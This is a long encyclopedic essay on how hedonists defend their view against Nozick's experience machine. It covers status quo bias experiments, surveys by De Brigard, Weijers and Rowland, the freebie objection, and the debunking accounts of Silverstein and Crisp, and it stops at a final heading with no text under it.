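# Defences of hedonism against Nozick's experience machine

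## Nozick's experience machine and the argument against hedonism

Hedonism is a theory of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. It holds that only pleasure is intrinsically good for a person and only pain intrinsically bad. The nineteenth-century British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held this view, but it had few defenders by the end of the twentieth century, as Matthew Silverstein (2000) observed in *In Defense of Happiness*. Philosophers usually reject it because of a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and asked whether they would connect to it for life. He expected readers to refuse, and many philosophers have taken this refusal to prove that a good life needs more than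 good experiences.

Well-being is only one standard for judging a life, since a life can be admirable or morally good and still go badly for the person who lives it. Conversely, Silverstein notes that enjoying someone else's misfortune may improve life for the person who enjoys it, however vile the enjoyment is. Philosophers call something's value for a person's own well-being its prudential value. This value is intrinsic if the thing is good for the person in itself, and instrumental if it is good because of what it brings about. Hedonists need this distinction because they do not deny that friendship or success makes a life better. To take an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, they can say that winning a Nobel Prize is good for the winner instrumentally, through the pleasure it causes. Hedonists also don't have to accept psychological hedonism,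 the claim that people want only pleasure. Someone could reject that claim about motives and still think that only pleasure is intrinsically good for people.

### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank to give them the experience of writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Users choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. After each two-year period, they spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next. While inside, they do not know they are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others, and Nozick told readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines.

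Nozick refined the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). Users now choose whether to program the rest of their lives in one go. Once inside, they forget having entered, so the thought that a machine is producing their pleasures cannot spoil them. An optional random device supplies uncertainty. The machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy, and whether anyone could really build one is irrelevant. Nozick asks whether life in the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture.

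Nozick's 1974 version already asked about plugging in "for life", although some summaries, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, describe the offer as a two-year stay. His later version drops the interruptions every two years, which had given some people a reason to refuse that a hedonist can accept. In one survey that used the 1974 text, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a concern about how the life would feel.

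Nozick gave three other reasons for refusing. We want to actually do things, such as write a novel, and not merely seem to do them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone long in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty ("there's no way he is"). And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Nozick then imagined a transformation machine that could first turn us into whoever we would like to be, and a result machine that could bring about in the world whatever we would have brought about ourselves. These disturbed him too, because the machines would be living our lives for us. He suggested that perhaps we desire to live, ourselves, in contact with reality. Later writers have mostly used that phrase to stand for all of his reasons.

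In the 1989 text, Nozick adds a case without a machine. He says we would not want our children to have a very satisfying life that rested on deceptions they never detected, in which critics only pretended to admire their work and an apparently faithful partner was having affairs.

### Why the argument reaches beyond hedonism

Hedonism, in its usual form, is one kind of mental statism, the view that only a person's mental states, as they feel from the inside, directly affect that person's well-being. Older critics tended to object that hedonists had picked the wrong mental states. Jennifer Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, borrows an example from the philosopher James Griffin: Sigmund Freud, in his final illness, preferred thinking in torment to having drugs dull his thoughts. If that was a sensible choice for Freud's own good, pleasure is not the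 only mental state worth having. But thinking is also a mental state, so a mental statist can simply add it to the states that directly affect well-being.

Adding other experiences to a theory of well-being does not protect it from the argument, because the machine can supply any experience, including lucid thought and a sense of achievement. The same problem faces the theory that people do well to the extent that they believe they are getting what they want, since people in the machine believe this. If a lifetime of the best experiences still lacks something, the missing thing is not an experience, and this counts against every version of mental statism. Eduardo Rivera-López (1998), in *What Does Nozick's Experience Machine Argument Really Prove?*, also concluded that the argument targets every version, but doubted that it was strong enough to refute them.

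Theories on which well-being consists in actually getting what one wants seem less vulnerable to the objection than hedonism, because most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine provides neither. Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, is not convinced that these theories avoid the objection. A few people say they would gladly plug in, and we tend to think that they are making a mistake, not that the machine would be best for them.

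### The argument in steps

Nozick never laid the argument out in premises. Fred Feldman's *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) likens the passage to a Rorschach test, in which different readers find different arguments. Feldman's complaint, as Bramble reports it, is that Nozick did not mention well-being in 1974 and wrote only about what "matters to us", which might be pure psychology. The passage even ends with a remark about the treatment of animals. In 1989, however, Nozick called the choice "a question of value", and most of the literature has read the argument as one about value. It runs roughly as follows:

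1. Most people, if someone offered them a lifetime in the machine, would refuse.
2. They refuse because they value contact with reality for its own sake.
3. Contact with reality is therefore intrinsically good for them.
4. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is intrinsically good for anyone. So hedonism is false.

As a deduction, this argument fails at step 3, because people can value something that is not good for them, even when most people value it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it does not follow that those who don't are mistaken. One could fix this by assuming that well-being consists in getting what one wants, but that assumption already rules out hedonism. In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, H. E. Baber (2008) contends that the thought experiment does rest on this assumption, and so cannot support or undermine any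 theory of well-being. Nozick had already rejected the assumption in 1989, when he wrote that the machine is inadequate because "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire the connection because it is important.

That remark suggests a stronger reading. If people value contact with reality because it is good for them, then their valuing it is evidence, though not proof, that it is good for them. Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten developed this argument in 2013, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reproduce their version in full. Its first premise is a stipulation that life in the machine would feel much better than life outside. Its second is an empirical claim that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. Two inferences to the best explanation follow. The first is that these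 people prefer reality because it matters intrinsically to them, and the second is that it matters intrinsically to so many of them because it has intrinsic prudential value. The argument concludes that it is rational to believe that hedonism is false, which is a more modest conclusion than that of the deductive version.

On this reading the gap at step 3 is no longer a fallacy, but each inference stands only until someone finds a better explanation, and there are rival explanations. Jason Kawall's *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* describes an offer of an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, but would require leaving home, family and friends for ever. Most people would turn that down as well, although the new life would be entirely real. Hawkins would refuse the machine because entering it means never learning what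 becomes of the people one loves, and would want to know this whether or not knowing it was of any benefit. We can learn nothing about well-being from a refusal of that sort. But to tell the self-interested refusals from the rest, we would need a theory of well-being, which is what is in dispute.

Bramble thinks the argument doesn't need the question of what we would choose. On this interpretation, Nozick asked it only to bring out the intuition that plugging in would not be best for a person. Hedonism entails that it would be best, so hedonism is false. Read this way, the argument is valid and doesn't rely on claims about desires. But it rests entirely on the intuition, and a hedonist can fairly ask where that intuition comes from.

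### A "knockdown" objection

Rivera-López remarked in 1998 that Nozick's argument was widely seen as conclusive and had hardly been discussed. Silverstein names Griffin, David Brink, Stephen Darwall and L. W. Sumner among the prominent philosophers who treated the experience machine as the definitive answer to hedonism and to mental-state theories in general. Sumner judged such theories "too interior and solipsistic" to describe well-being correctly. In anthologies of moral philosophy, Nozick's passage was often the only reply to hedonism.

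Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, listed authors who had stated or implied that the machine was a knockdown refutation of hedonism or of mental statism. The list has 28 entries, which Weijers presents as only a sample. Surprisingly, it includes a hedonist, Feldman, for a 2002 article. Feldman later described a form of hedonism that is not a form of mental statism. Roger Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, attributed hedonism's decline to two objections, the machine and the much older charge that hedonism is a philosophy fit for swine.

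Eden Lin (2016) noted in *How To Use the Experience Machine* that many philosophers had come to deny that the machine counts against hedonism at all. Lin holds that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out.

### Two weak replies

One weak defence of hedonism is that we refuse to plug in because the machine might go wrong. Sumner's examples are power failures, sadistic operators and an invasion by fundamentalist zealots, any of which would make plugging in a bad bet for a hedonist too. Silverstein, who wants to save hedonism, rejects this reply, since anyone who can imagine the machine can imagine a reliable one. Most people will still refuse even if we add a free trial and enough misery to keep the bliss from becoming dull. Bramble would ask whether plugging in was best for someone in a case where nothing in fact went wrong.

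People told to assume that the machine works may not do so, and surveys have found that many refusals rest on worries the thought experiment rules out. This is a reason to be careful about counting refusals as evidence against hedonism, but it does not help hedonists answer a reader who accepts the stipulations and still finds the life lacking.

The other weak reply is that we refuse because of the horror we would feel between making the decision and flipping the switch. Nozick answered in 1974 that a few moments of distress are nothing compared to a lifetime of bliss, and that there is no reason for distress if the decision is the best one. Silverstein adds that the horror itself shows that people want more than artificial experiences, because they would not feel it otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that we can set the distress aside, because many people avoid the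 dentist. Distress may well affect what people would choose, but the argument relies on a judgement about which life is better, and people who avoid the dentist do not usually believe that they are better off with bad teeth.

### Where the serious defences strike

Adam Kolber attacks step 2, the claim that people refuse because they value contact with reality. In 1994 he reversed the choice by asking whether people already connected to a machine would leave it. Many would stay, which suggests that status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are, accounts for part of the refusal. Silverstein and Crisp mainly attack step 3. They can accept that we value contact with reality for its own sake, because their explanations of this attachment do not require such contact to be intrinsically good for us. Silverstein traces the attachment to the way past happiness has shaped our desires,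 and Crisp traces it to the advantages that such values gave our ancestors.

Feldman disputes an assumption behind step 4, that a hedonist must also be a mental statist. If pleasure taken in something true can be worth more than the same pleasure taken in something false, a hedonist can consistently agree with Nozick that life in the machine is not the best life.

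## Kolber's reversed choice and the experiments on status quo bias

Adam Kolber was an undergraduate when he published the reversed choice in 1994, in which people already in the machine decide whether to leave. They would lose a good deal of pleasure by leaving, and he thought that many would rather stay. Kolber and Nozick both describe a choice between the same two lives, one more pleasant and the other real, so people who refuse Nozick's offer because they value contact with reality should want to leave the machine for the same reason. If they would instead keep whichever life they already had, their refusal is weak evidence of what they value.

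An opponent of hedonism could reply that people outside the machine judge correctly and people inside do not. Kolber answers that we would need a reason to favour the views of those outside. Someone in the machine who has just learned the truth knows as much about the two lives as someone outside who has just heard the offer. The psychologist Joshua Greene independently came up with a reversed version of the case.

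If Kolber is right, refusing the machine is poor evidence that people value reality for its own sake, so step 2 of Nozick's argument loses its support. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, defends the reversal but adds that hedonism "is not magically saved" by it. He points to Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who dies happy in the false belief that his family loves him and his community respects him. Many people think this man's life went worse than it seemed to him, and status quo bias doesn't obviously explain why.

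Psychologists have found the bias in more ordinary choices. Weijers describes experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then let them swap at no cost. Only about 10% did. In a study of electricity customers, two groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group picked the combination labelled as their current one, and 6% picked the other group's. This is possibly because people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Connecting to the machine means losing one's whole present life, so the effect could be large.

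### De Brigard's vignettes

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a survey based on the reversed choice in 2010. Respondents imagine opening the door to a man in a black jacket and sunglasses who introduces himself as Mr Smith. He tells them that neurophysiologists plugged their brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that everything they have experienced came from a computer program. They can stay connected or go back to reality. Mr Smith's description of their real life varied between groups, and each of the main versions went to 24 students, according to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for the first three versions below.

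| Real life outside the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| No description | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| "Not at all like" the life experienced so far | 41% |

People tend to quote the 13% figure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, gives no other result from De Brigard. In that version, students were told that their real life was in a prison cell, and three of 24 chose reality. Someone can care a good deal about reality and still not want to go to prison for it. The two neutral versions, which either didn't describe real life or said only that it was unlike the present one, are a fairer test, and roughly half the students given them chose reality.

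That is still well below the 84% of students (66 of 79) who chose reality when Weijers gave them Nozick's 1974 text. But De Brigard did not give his students Nozick's own case, so the comparison is between different groups in different conditions, as Weijers concedes in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* With 24 people in a group, the margin of error is also about 20 percentage points either way.

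The Monaco result is the most interesting because half of the students turned down a life that was real and apparently more enjoyable than their own. A preference for the life they knew explains this easily, whereas it is hard to explain if they cared above all about reality or only about pleasure. De Brigard still holds this view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as another factor that may influence the choice.

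### Bias or attachment

Basil Smith, in *Can we test the experience machine?* (2011), objected that people who left De Brigard's machine would also lose their relationships and have to start again among strangers. Wanting to keep one's family and friends is not a bias, so if that is why people stay, the reversal does not show that they are irrational.

Smith ran his own surveys with a more varied sample from two countries. In a version comparable to De Brigard's second neutral one, 71% would have stayed in the machine, against De Brigard's 59%. Weijers takes the similar results as some evidence that students' answers are not unusual, and attributes most of the difference to Smith's heavier emphasis on having to begin a new life. That explanation also supports Smith's objection, since more people stayed when the loss was more vivid. Weijers accepts that lost relationships may have exaggerated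 the appearance of status quo bias, but thinks a real effect remains.

Weijers had included the same loss in his own reversed case. A philosopher at a conference learns that the life he knows is simulated, and takes a pill to visit reality. Reality is a little duller than the machine. Most of his friends and family are in machines or never existed, and his father turns out not to be the man he knew. A second pill would take him back with no memory of the visit. Weijers argues that if it is rational to go back for the sake of one's family, this supports hedonism, because the family in the machine is not real.

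This reply only half succeeds. People who go back do seem to think that something matters more than contact with reality, but that something need not be pleasure. They may be attached to particular people and unable to stop thinking of them as people, and a hedonist cannot treat that attachment as good in itself.

In 2018 Weijers tested the effect of relationships directly. He gave 140 American adults a scenario close to Nozick's but with fewer distractions, in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine, and asked what would be best for them. Of these, 42% said they should accept. In a version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. But a hedonist would have predicted the same shift,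 because reality is lonelier without family or friends. In the first survey, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more inclined to accept, although Weijers had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for doing so.

### Choosing for a stranger

Reversing the choice makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it. Weijers therefore wrote a case meant to favour neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now settle permanently in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. Respondents say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

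About 55% chose the machine for Boris, whereas only 16% had chosen it for themselves in Nozick's case. Status quo bias does not explain the whole difference of about 40 points, because respondents were now choosing for someone else, who had already spent half a life in a machine, and Weijers had also removed some irrelevant features of Nozick's text. Using intermediate versions of the scenario, he attributes 16 points to the clearer text, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

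An earlier pair of surveys isolates that last effect. Both asked about a stranger, but only one gave him a past divided between the machine and reality. In that survey 75 of 124 people (60%) chose the machine, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) in the other. If the divided past made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 5% of the time (p = 0.051), which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test for a difference in either direction would give a weaker result. Status quo bias probably does affect the answers, but on these figures it accounts for less than a third of the change between Nozick's case and Boris's.

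A majority choosing the machine also does not show that the majority are hedonists. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would have a far more enjoyable life there. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris in itself but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since 87% stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison and only 50% when it was Monaco. The 45% who chose reality for Boris are a further difficulty for hedonists, because they gave up a great deal of pleasure on his behalf in a case designed to remove the bias that was supposed to explain such answers.

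Weijers himself thinks that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories, and that philosophers who want to use an experience machine should use this one.

### Refusals that break the rules

Some people refuse the machine for reasons that the thought experiment excludes. Weijers asked his respondents to explain their answers to Nozick's case. He judged that 34% of those who chose reality had rejected one of the case's stipulations, for example by worrying that the machine would fail, and that another 10% had imagined things not in the text, such as a frightening machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he counted people who called the machine "unnatural", although its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

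Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), found one or other of these failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Löhr also found that philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople's across versions of the case.

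These answers make the headline figure less reliable, but they don't overturn the majority. If we drop the 44% of refusals that Weijers faulted and keep everyone who wanted to plug in, about three quarters of the remaining respondents still choose reality. However, a person can give an acceptable reason for a choice that a bias produced, and Weijers warns that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

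When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a less invasive offer, a pill that gives pleasurable experiences, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. This may be partly because pills are more familiar than tanks with electrodes. But the pill also changes the question, since people who take it still live among real people and do real things, and merely feel better about it than their situation warrants. Someone who thinks contact with reality is essential to a good life could therefore consistently take it.

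### Two lives that feel the same

Critics of hedonism have responded to these surveys by replacing the choice with an identical-lives comparison, in which nobody has to switch from one life to another. In Crisp's version, one person lives a rich and autonomous life, writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and shows courage, wit and love. A second person has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us think the first is better. Crisp, a hedonist, accepts that we think so but offers an evolutionary explanation of why.

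Lin bases the argument against hedonism directly on this judgement. Life A is higher in welfare than life B, its counterpart in the machine. If hedonism were true, A would not be higher in welfare than B, so hedonism is false. The argument is not about what we would choose, or even what we value, and since neither life changes, there is no status quo to favour.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement distorts the comparison. In Crisp's example, the novelist and scientist living the real life contributes something to the world and the person in the machine does not, so we may be admiring the first life rather than judging how well it went for the person living it. Lin's version reduces this worry because nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, though we could still give moral credit to a real life full of achievements.

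Rowland rewrote the Boris case to compare two equally pleasant lives. In his version, Boris's best experiences are split evenly between the machine and reality, and he will be equally happy whichever he chooses. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (90%) said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

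The form had no box for "equal", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission undermines the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference, that most explained why reality matters in itself, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly between the two boxes. The written explanations are good evidence, but the argument about an even split is weaker, because people who are nearly indifferent may all choose the same box.

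### The freebie objection

Weijers and Nicholls argue that they would, and that they would be right to. Nobody should be completely certain of any theory of well-being. When two lives contain the same pleasure and one of them also contains contact with reality, reality is a "freebie", a possible benefit that costs nothing. Suppose that someone is 95% confident in hedonism, that each life contains pleasure worth 100, and that reality would add 10 if hedonism turned out to be false. The life in the machine is worth 100 either way. The expected value of the real life is:

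0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 110 = 100.5

So even a convinced hedonist should pick the real life for Boris, and Rowland's 90% could in principle include many hedonists. The same trick would work against other theories. Weijers and Nicholls say that if two lives satisfied people's desires equally but one was much happier, even a staunch believer in the desire theory should choose the happier life, in case the theory is wrong.

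The choice is more informative when people must give up some pleasure to stay in reality. If the machine offered pleasure worth 101, the person who is 95% confident in hedonism would take it, while someone who thought there was an even chance that reality mattered would value the real life at 105 and keep it. Nozick's original offer also required this sacrifice, since the machine promised bliss.

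However, the calculation concerns what to choose under uncertainty, whereas Lin asks which life is better. Someone may take a free lottery ticket without believing that it will win. Likewise, a 95% hedonist can choose the real life as a precaution and still judge that the two lives are probably equal in welfare. The expected-value argument therefore does not challenge Lin's premise. Weijers and Nicholls try to connect the two questions by saying that choosing, preferring and intuitively valuing one thing more highly are "effectively equivalent in most cases". This psychological claim may be true of people filling in a quick survey, but it needs evidence. Without that evidence, the objection weakens Rowland's survey as support for Lin but does not refute Lin's argument for anyone who, on reflection, finds the real life better.

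Weijers and Nicholls propose a survey that would avoid the problem. People would read about two completed lives, one very happy in the machine and one only slightly happy in reality, and rate from 1 to 10 how good each was for the person who lived it. This allows ties and makes people weigh reality against pleasure. Weijers and Nicholls would count the result against hedonism unless the vast majority rated the machine life higher. By that standard, 55% for the machine in the Boris case would not be nearly enough.

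In *Red or Blue Pill?*, the economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte (2023) designed an experiment to measure, in money, how much people value reality in a more everyday setting. Participants decide for another participant, Alex, who will receive two books with handwritten notes from their authors. The notes may be original or fake, and Alex prefers the originals, though nobody could tell the difference. Participants say how much of Alex's cash bonus they would give up to get him the originals, both when he will learn which he has and when he will not. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of what the person believes, 29% gave weight to both belief and reality, and 22% counted only belief. Only the last group answered as a mental statist would. But participants knew what Alex wanted, so the others may have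 been respecting his wishes, or may think that people do well when they get what they want, whether or not contact with reality is good for them in itself.

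## Silverstein and Crisp on why we want contact with reality

Status quo bias cannot explain why people think the real life is better when two lives feel exactly the same, so Silverstein and Crisp try to explain why we are attached to reality.

### From caring to well-being

Nozick's argument fails as a deduction because people can value things that aren't good for them. Silverstein explains why it can look valid all the same. In 1989 Nozick moved back and forth between asking whether we care about anything besides our experiences and asking whether anything else matters. A person who says it matters whether it rains today probably means only that they have hopes which depend on the weather. A person who says that philosophy is all that matters in life may mean that nothing else makes a life good. If we care about more than our experiences, then more than our experiences matters in the weaker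 sense. But the conclusion that there is more to a good life than happiness follows only if it matters in the stronger sense. (Silverstein writes of happiness rather than pleasure, but he means a class of experiences, so he is still defending a mental-state theory.)

A critic of hedonism therefore needs a premise that connects what people want with what is good for them. One candidate is that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Griffin and other philosophers who rely on the machine reject this, because people often get what they most wanted and are no better off. A more modest premise is that if nearly everyone wants something for its own sake, it must be good for them. This excludes wealth, which people want for what it can buy.

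Silverstein's counterexample is a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes them enormously addictive. Almost everyone craves cigarettes constantly, neglects the rest of their life and is unhappy as a result. Smoking gives them no pleasure, but they want each cigarette for its own sake. They turn down a proven cure from the American Cancer Society because they no longer care about happiness or anything except smoking. Their desire to smoke is intrinsic and nearly universal, yet it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

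The example shows that such desires can be mistaken, which is all Silverstein needs at this stage. It does not favour hedonism over pluralism, the view that several things, usually including pleasure, are intrinsically good for people. The smokers have no pleasure, but they also neglect their friendships and anything else a pluralist would count as good. A critic could add that a drug produced their craving, and that a desire for reality that survives careful thought is better evidence of what is good for people. Silverstein accepts that desires are some evidence, since any search for the good life has to start from what people want.

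### Values other than well-being

People may refuse the machine because the life it offers is bad for reasons unrelated to their own well-being. Someone inside it cannot repay a debt or help a person in need. Nozick tried to remove this moral concern by letting everyone else plug in too. Silverstein thinks this worked, but that concerns about two other kinds of value remain. We may find a life in a tank ugly. It may also lack perfectionist value, the value of developing what is central to human nature. Marx, for example, thought people were by nature productive and social, and someone floating in a tank is neither, however well the life is going for them.

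Griffin denies that his preference for reality is moral or aesthetic. He says he prefers it because "it would make for a better life for me to live". Silverstein replies that Griffin offers no argument for this, and that we can't rely on his confidence because people find it too difficult to separate these kinds of value.

That is a fair reply to Griffin, but it only creates doubt. If we cannot tell which value we are responding to, it may be well-being, and Silverstein admits that the point weakens the intuition without removing it. Nozick's example of the deceived children is also harder to dismiss as a confusion, because parents who hope that nobody is deceiving their children usually hope so for the children's sake, not because an undeceived life is more admirable. Even Bramble (2016), who defends hedonism in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks that many of us can concentrate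 on well-being, put our fears and biases aside, and still feel that plugging in would not be best.

Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, makes a related point without assuming that anyone is confused. People can knowingly give up some of their own well-being for something else they value. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades seems to do this, and we admire him because it is a sacrifice. If keeping one's commitments always added to one's well-being, his act would just be prudent. Someone who refuses the machine out of loyalty to real friends could also be making a sacrifice. Nicholas Kreuder's 2023 response to the machine, *The Good Life and the Life That's Good for You*, takes its title from a similar distinction.

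### How happiness shapes what we want

Silverstein's main defence relies on a theory of desire from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. We become more likely to want an activity again when it makes us happy, and less likely when it makes us unhappy. We come to want the activity itself. Someone may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable, and after some years want to do it for its own sake. They would continue even if the enjoyment stopped, until enough unpleasant experience removed the desire. Mill gave the example of money, which has no more appeal in itself than a heap of pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, but often end up wanting to have it more than they want to spend it.

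This explains why people want things other than happiness, but not why they would choose those things over happiness. Silverstein explains that choice using what Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to get less of it. Scholars enjoy their work most when they are curious about the subject and forget themselves, and artists when they are absorbed in what they are making. Because pursuing happiness directly tends to disappoint us, we lose the desire to pursue it that way, while our desire for friendship and autonomy grows because they keep making us happy.

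Our attachment to reality would develop in the same way. Deception usually ends in suffering, so we learn to want the truth, and eventually we want it for its own sake. We still want it when we are offered a machine in which ignorance would do no harm. We can learn this only from deceptions we discover, since a person who never finds out has nothing to regret. We would then be applying that lesson to the machine, where discovery is impossible.

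If this theory is right, people who have mostly found the truth painful should be more willing to plug in. Weijers's tentative finding that recently depressed people were more willing to accept the machine fits this. But such people would also gain more from the machine, so the finding is weak evidence for the theory.

Silverstein draws three conclusions, each more ambitious than the last. The first is that hedonists can explain why we reject the machine. The second is that our intuitions are unreliable in a case so unlike the ones that formed them. The third is that our desires, because they all come from happiness, are evidence that happiness is the only thing intrinsically good for us.

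### How much the theory of desire proves

Silverstein is explaining the origin of our desires, not their objects, so he is not assuming psychological hedonism, the claim that people want only pleasure, though he may seem to be. Someone who came to love the sea during happy childhood holidays now wants to be by the sea. Brandt's own examples of what people want include knowledge and the welfare of their children. Lemos (2004) replies to Silverstein while defending the machine as an argument against psychological hedonism, but Silverstein agrees that the machine shows we care about more than our experiences.

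Silverstein's account is a debunking explanation, one that would explain why we hold a judgement whether or not the judgement were true. If it is correct, we would want contact with reality even if such contact had no intrinsic value for us. This doesn't show that it has none, but it weakens the inference in Weijers and Schouten's version of Nozick's argument, which treats the widespread preference for reality as evidence of reality's prudential value. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2010, published as Sharon Hewitt) adds that people may get the most pleasure by treating things other than pleasure as ends in themselves. In that case, hedonism would recommend the attitude that makes us reject the machine.

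Silverstein argues that our intuitions are unreliable here, quoting R. M. Hare's view that ordinary intuitions exist to deal with ordinary cases. But the world of joyless smokers is also a very unusual case, and Silverstein relies on our intuition that smoking does its inhabitants no good. The argument also has much less force against examples of ordinary deception, such as Nozick's deceived children or Kagan's businessman. A hedonist could reply that lifelong deception with no bad effects is unusual too, but it is far closer to ordinary experience than an experience machine is.

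The claim that our desires support hedonism is much weaker. Silverstein argues that if happiness were not the only intrinsic good, it would be a mysterious coincidence that all our desires are connected with it. This argument works only if happiness lies behind every desire. Brandt believed that it did, but in a footnote Silverstein calls this Brandt's most controversial claim and says that his own arguments require happiness to be only "a large part of the story". That is enough to cast doubt on one particular intuition but not to establish the coincidence, because a pluralist could point to the desires that have another source. One of these might be curiosity, which Hawkins describes as a stubborn desire that people often have even when knowing would not be good for them.

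Even if happiness lay behind every desire, pluralists could explain why. Friendship and knowledge may be good for us in themselves, and enjoying them may be how we learn to want them. The origin of our desires also seems to be the wrong kind of evidence for what is good for us. Natural selection presumably gave us the capacity for pleasure because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it doesn't follow that survival and reproduction are the only things good for us. Railton, who supplied much of Silverstein's theory, thought this line of argument for hedonism was strong, but he was not a hedonist. He held a form of the view that well-being consists in satisfying desires.

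### Crisp's evolutionary explanation

Crisp published his defence in *Hedonism Reconsidered* and in chapter 4 of his book *Reasons and the Good*, both in 2006. It treats enjoyment as a feeling. Many philosophers reject this view because sunbathing and solving a crossword seem to have no feeling in common. In a review of *Reasons and the Good*, Chris Heathwood explains that Crisp answers them by comparing enjoyment with colour. Red and blue look very different but are both colours, and enjoyable experiences are likewise different ways of feeling good. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), Crisp adds that it makes perfect sense to ask people whether they enjoyed lying in the sun more than reading philosophy.

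Heathwood objects that this does not explain why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones aren't. He also describes a professional wine taster who, by the hundredth sip, no longer enjoys the wine but can still identify its taste. If the taste is the same and the enjoyment has gone, enjoyment seems to depend on the taster's attitude to the sensation rather than being part of it.

If enjoyment is a feeling, a novelist and a person in the machine who has exactly the same experiences enjoy their lives equally. Crisp cannot agree with Feldman that the novelist's pleasure is worth more because the novel is real.

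To explain why the novelist's life still seems better, Crisp argues that hunter-gatherers who brought back more food would have gained status, so people came to value accomplishment. He suggests that our valuing it now may be "a kind of collective bad faith" inherited from practices that nobody thought much about. People who valued honesty and authenticity would also have had an advantage, because they would have been better at avoiding deception and so at understanding the world. In *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, Crisp combines this with the paradox of hedonism. People who believe that accomplishment is valuable in itself may pursue it harder than hedonists would, and get more enjoyment as a result.

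Unlike Silverstein's theory, this explanation does not depend on what has made each person happy, so it can more easily explain why so many people share the intuition. But it ties the intuition less closely to pleasure, because a group that found more food would have had an advantage whether or not its members enjoyed hunting.

Crisp concedes that the evolutionary story alone does not debunk the value of accomplishment, and he offers further arguments. In one, a woman writes a great novel out of a sense of aesthetic duty but enjoys neither the writing nor the praise. Crisp doubts that her life is good for her. Many pluralists could agree, because they can say that accomplishment benefits people only if they enjoy it. The example may show that a good life needs enjoyment, but for hedonism to be true, a good life must also need nothing else.

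Crisp also argues that accomplishment looks insignificant when we compare one novel with everything else in the universe, and that its value depends on our having free will. Hedonists don't have to solve either problem, because enjoyment is good whether or not it is significant or free. But these arguments apply mainly to accomplishment and autonomy, since a person can want a faithful partner without claiming that the relationship has cosmic importance.

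More recently, Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* has questioned whether reality as such matters. Crisp imagines a machine that connects many people to one virtual world, where they can make friends and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that demands as much skill and planning as the real one. This machine would offer much of what Nozick's lacks. That is a good reason to doubt that we need the physical world in particular, but it doesn't rescue hedonism, because a pluralist could count real friendships formed in a virtual world as good in themselves. Crisp accepts that if hedonism has a problem, it is that it leaves out values other than pleasure.

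### Does evolution debunk pleasure too?

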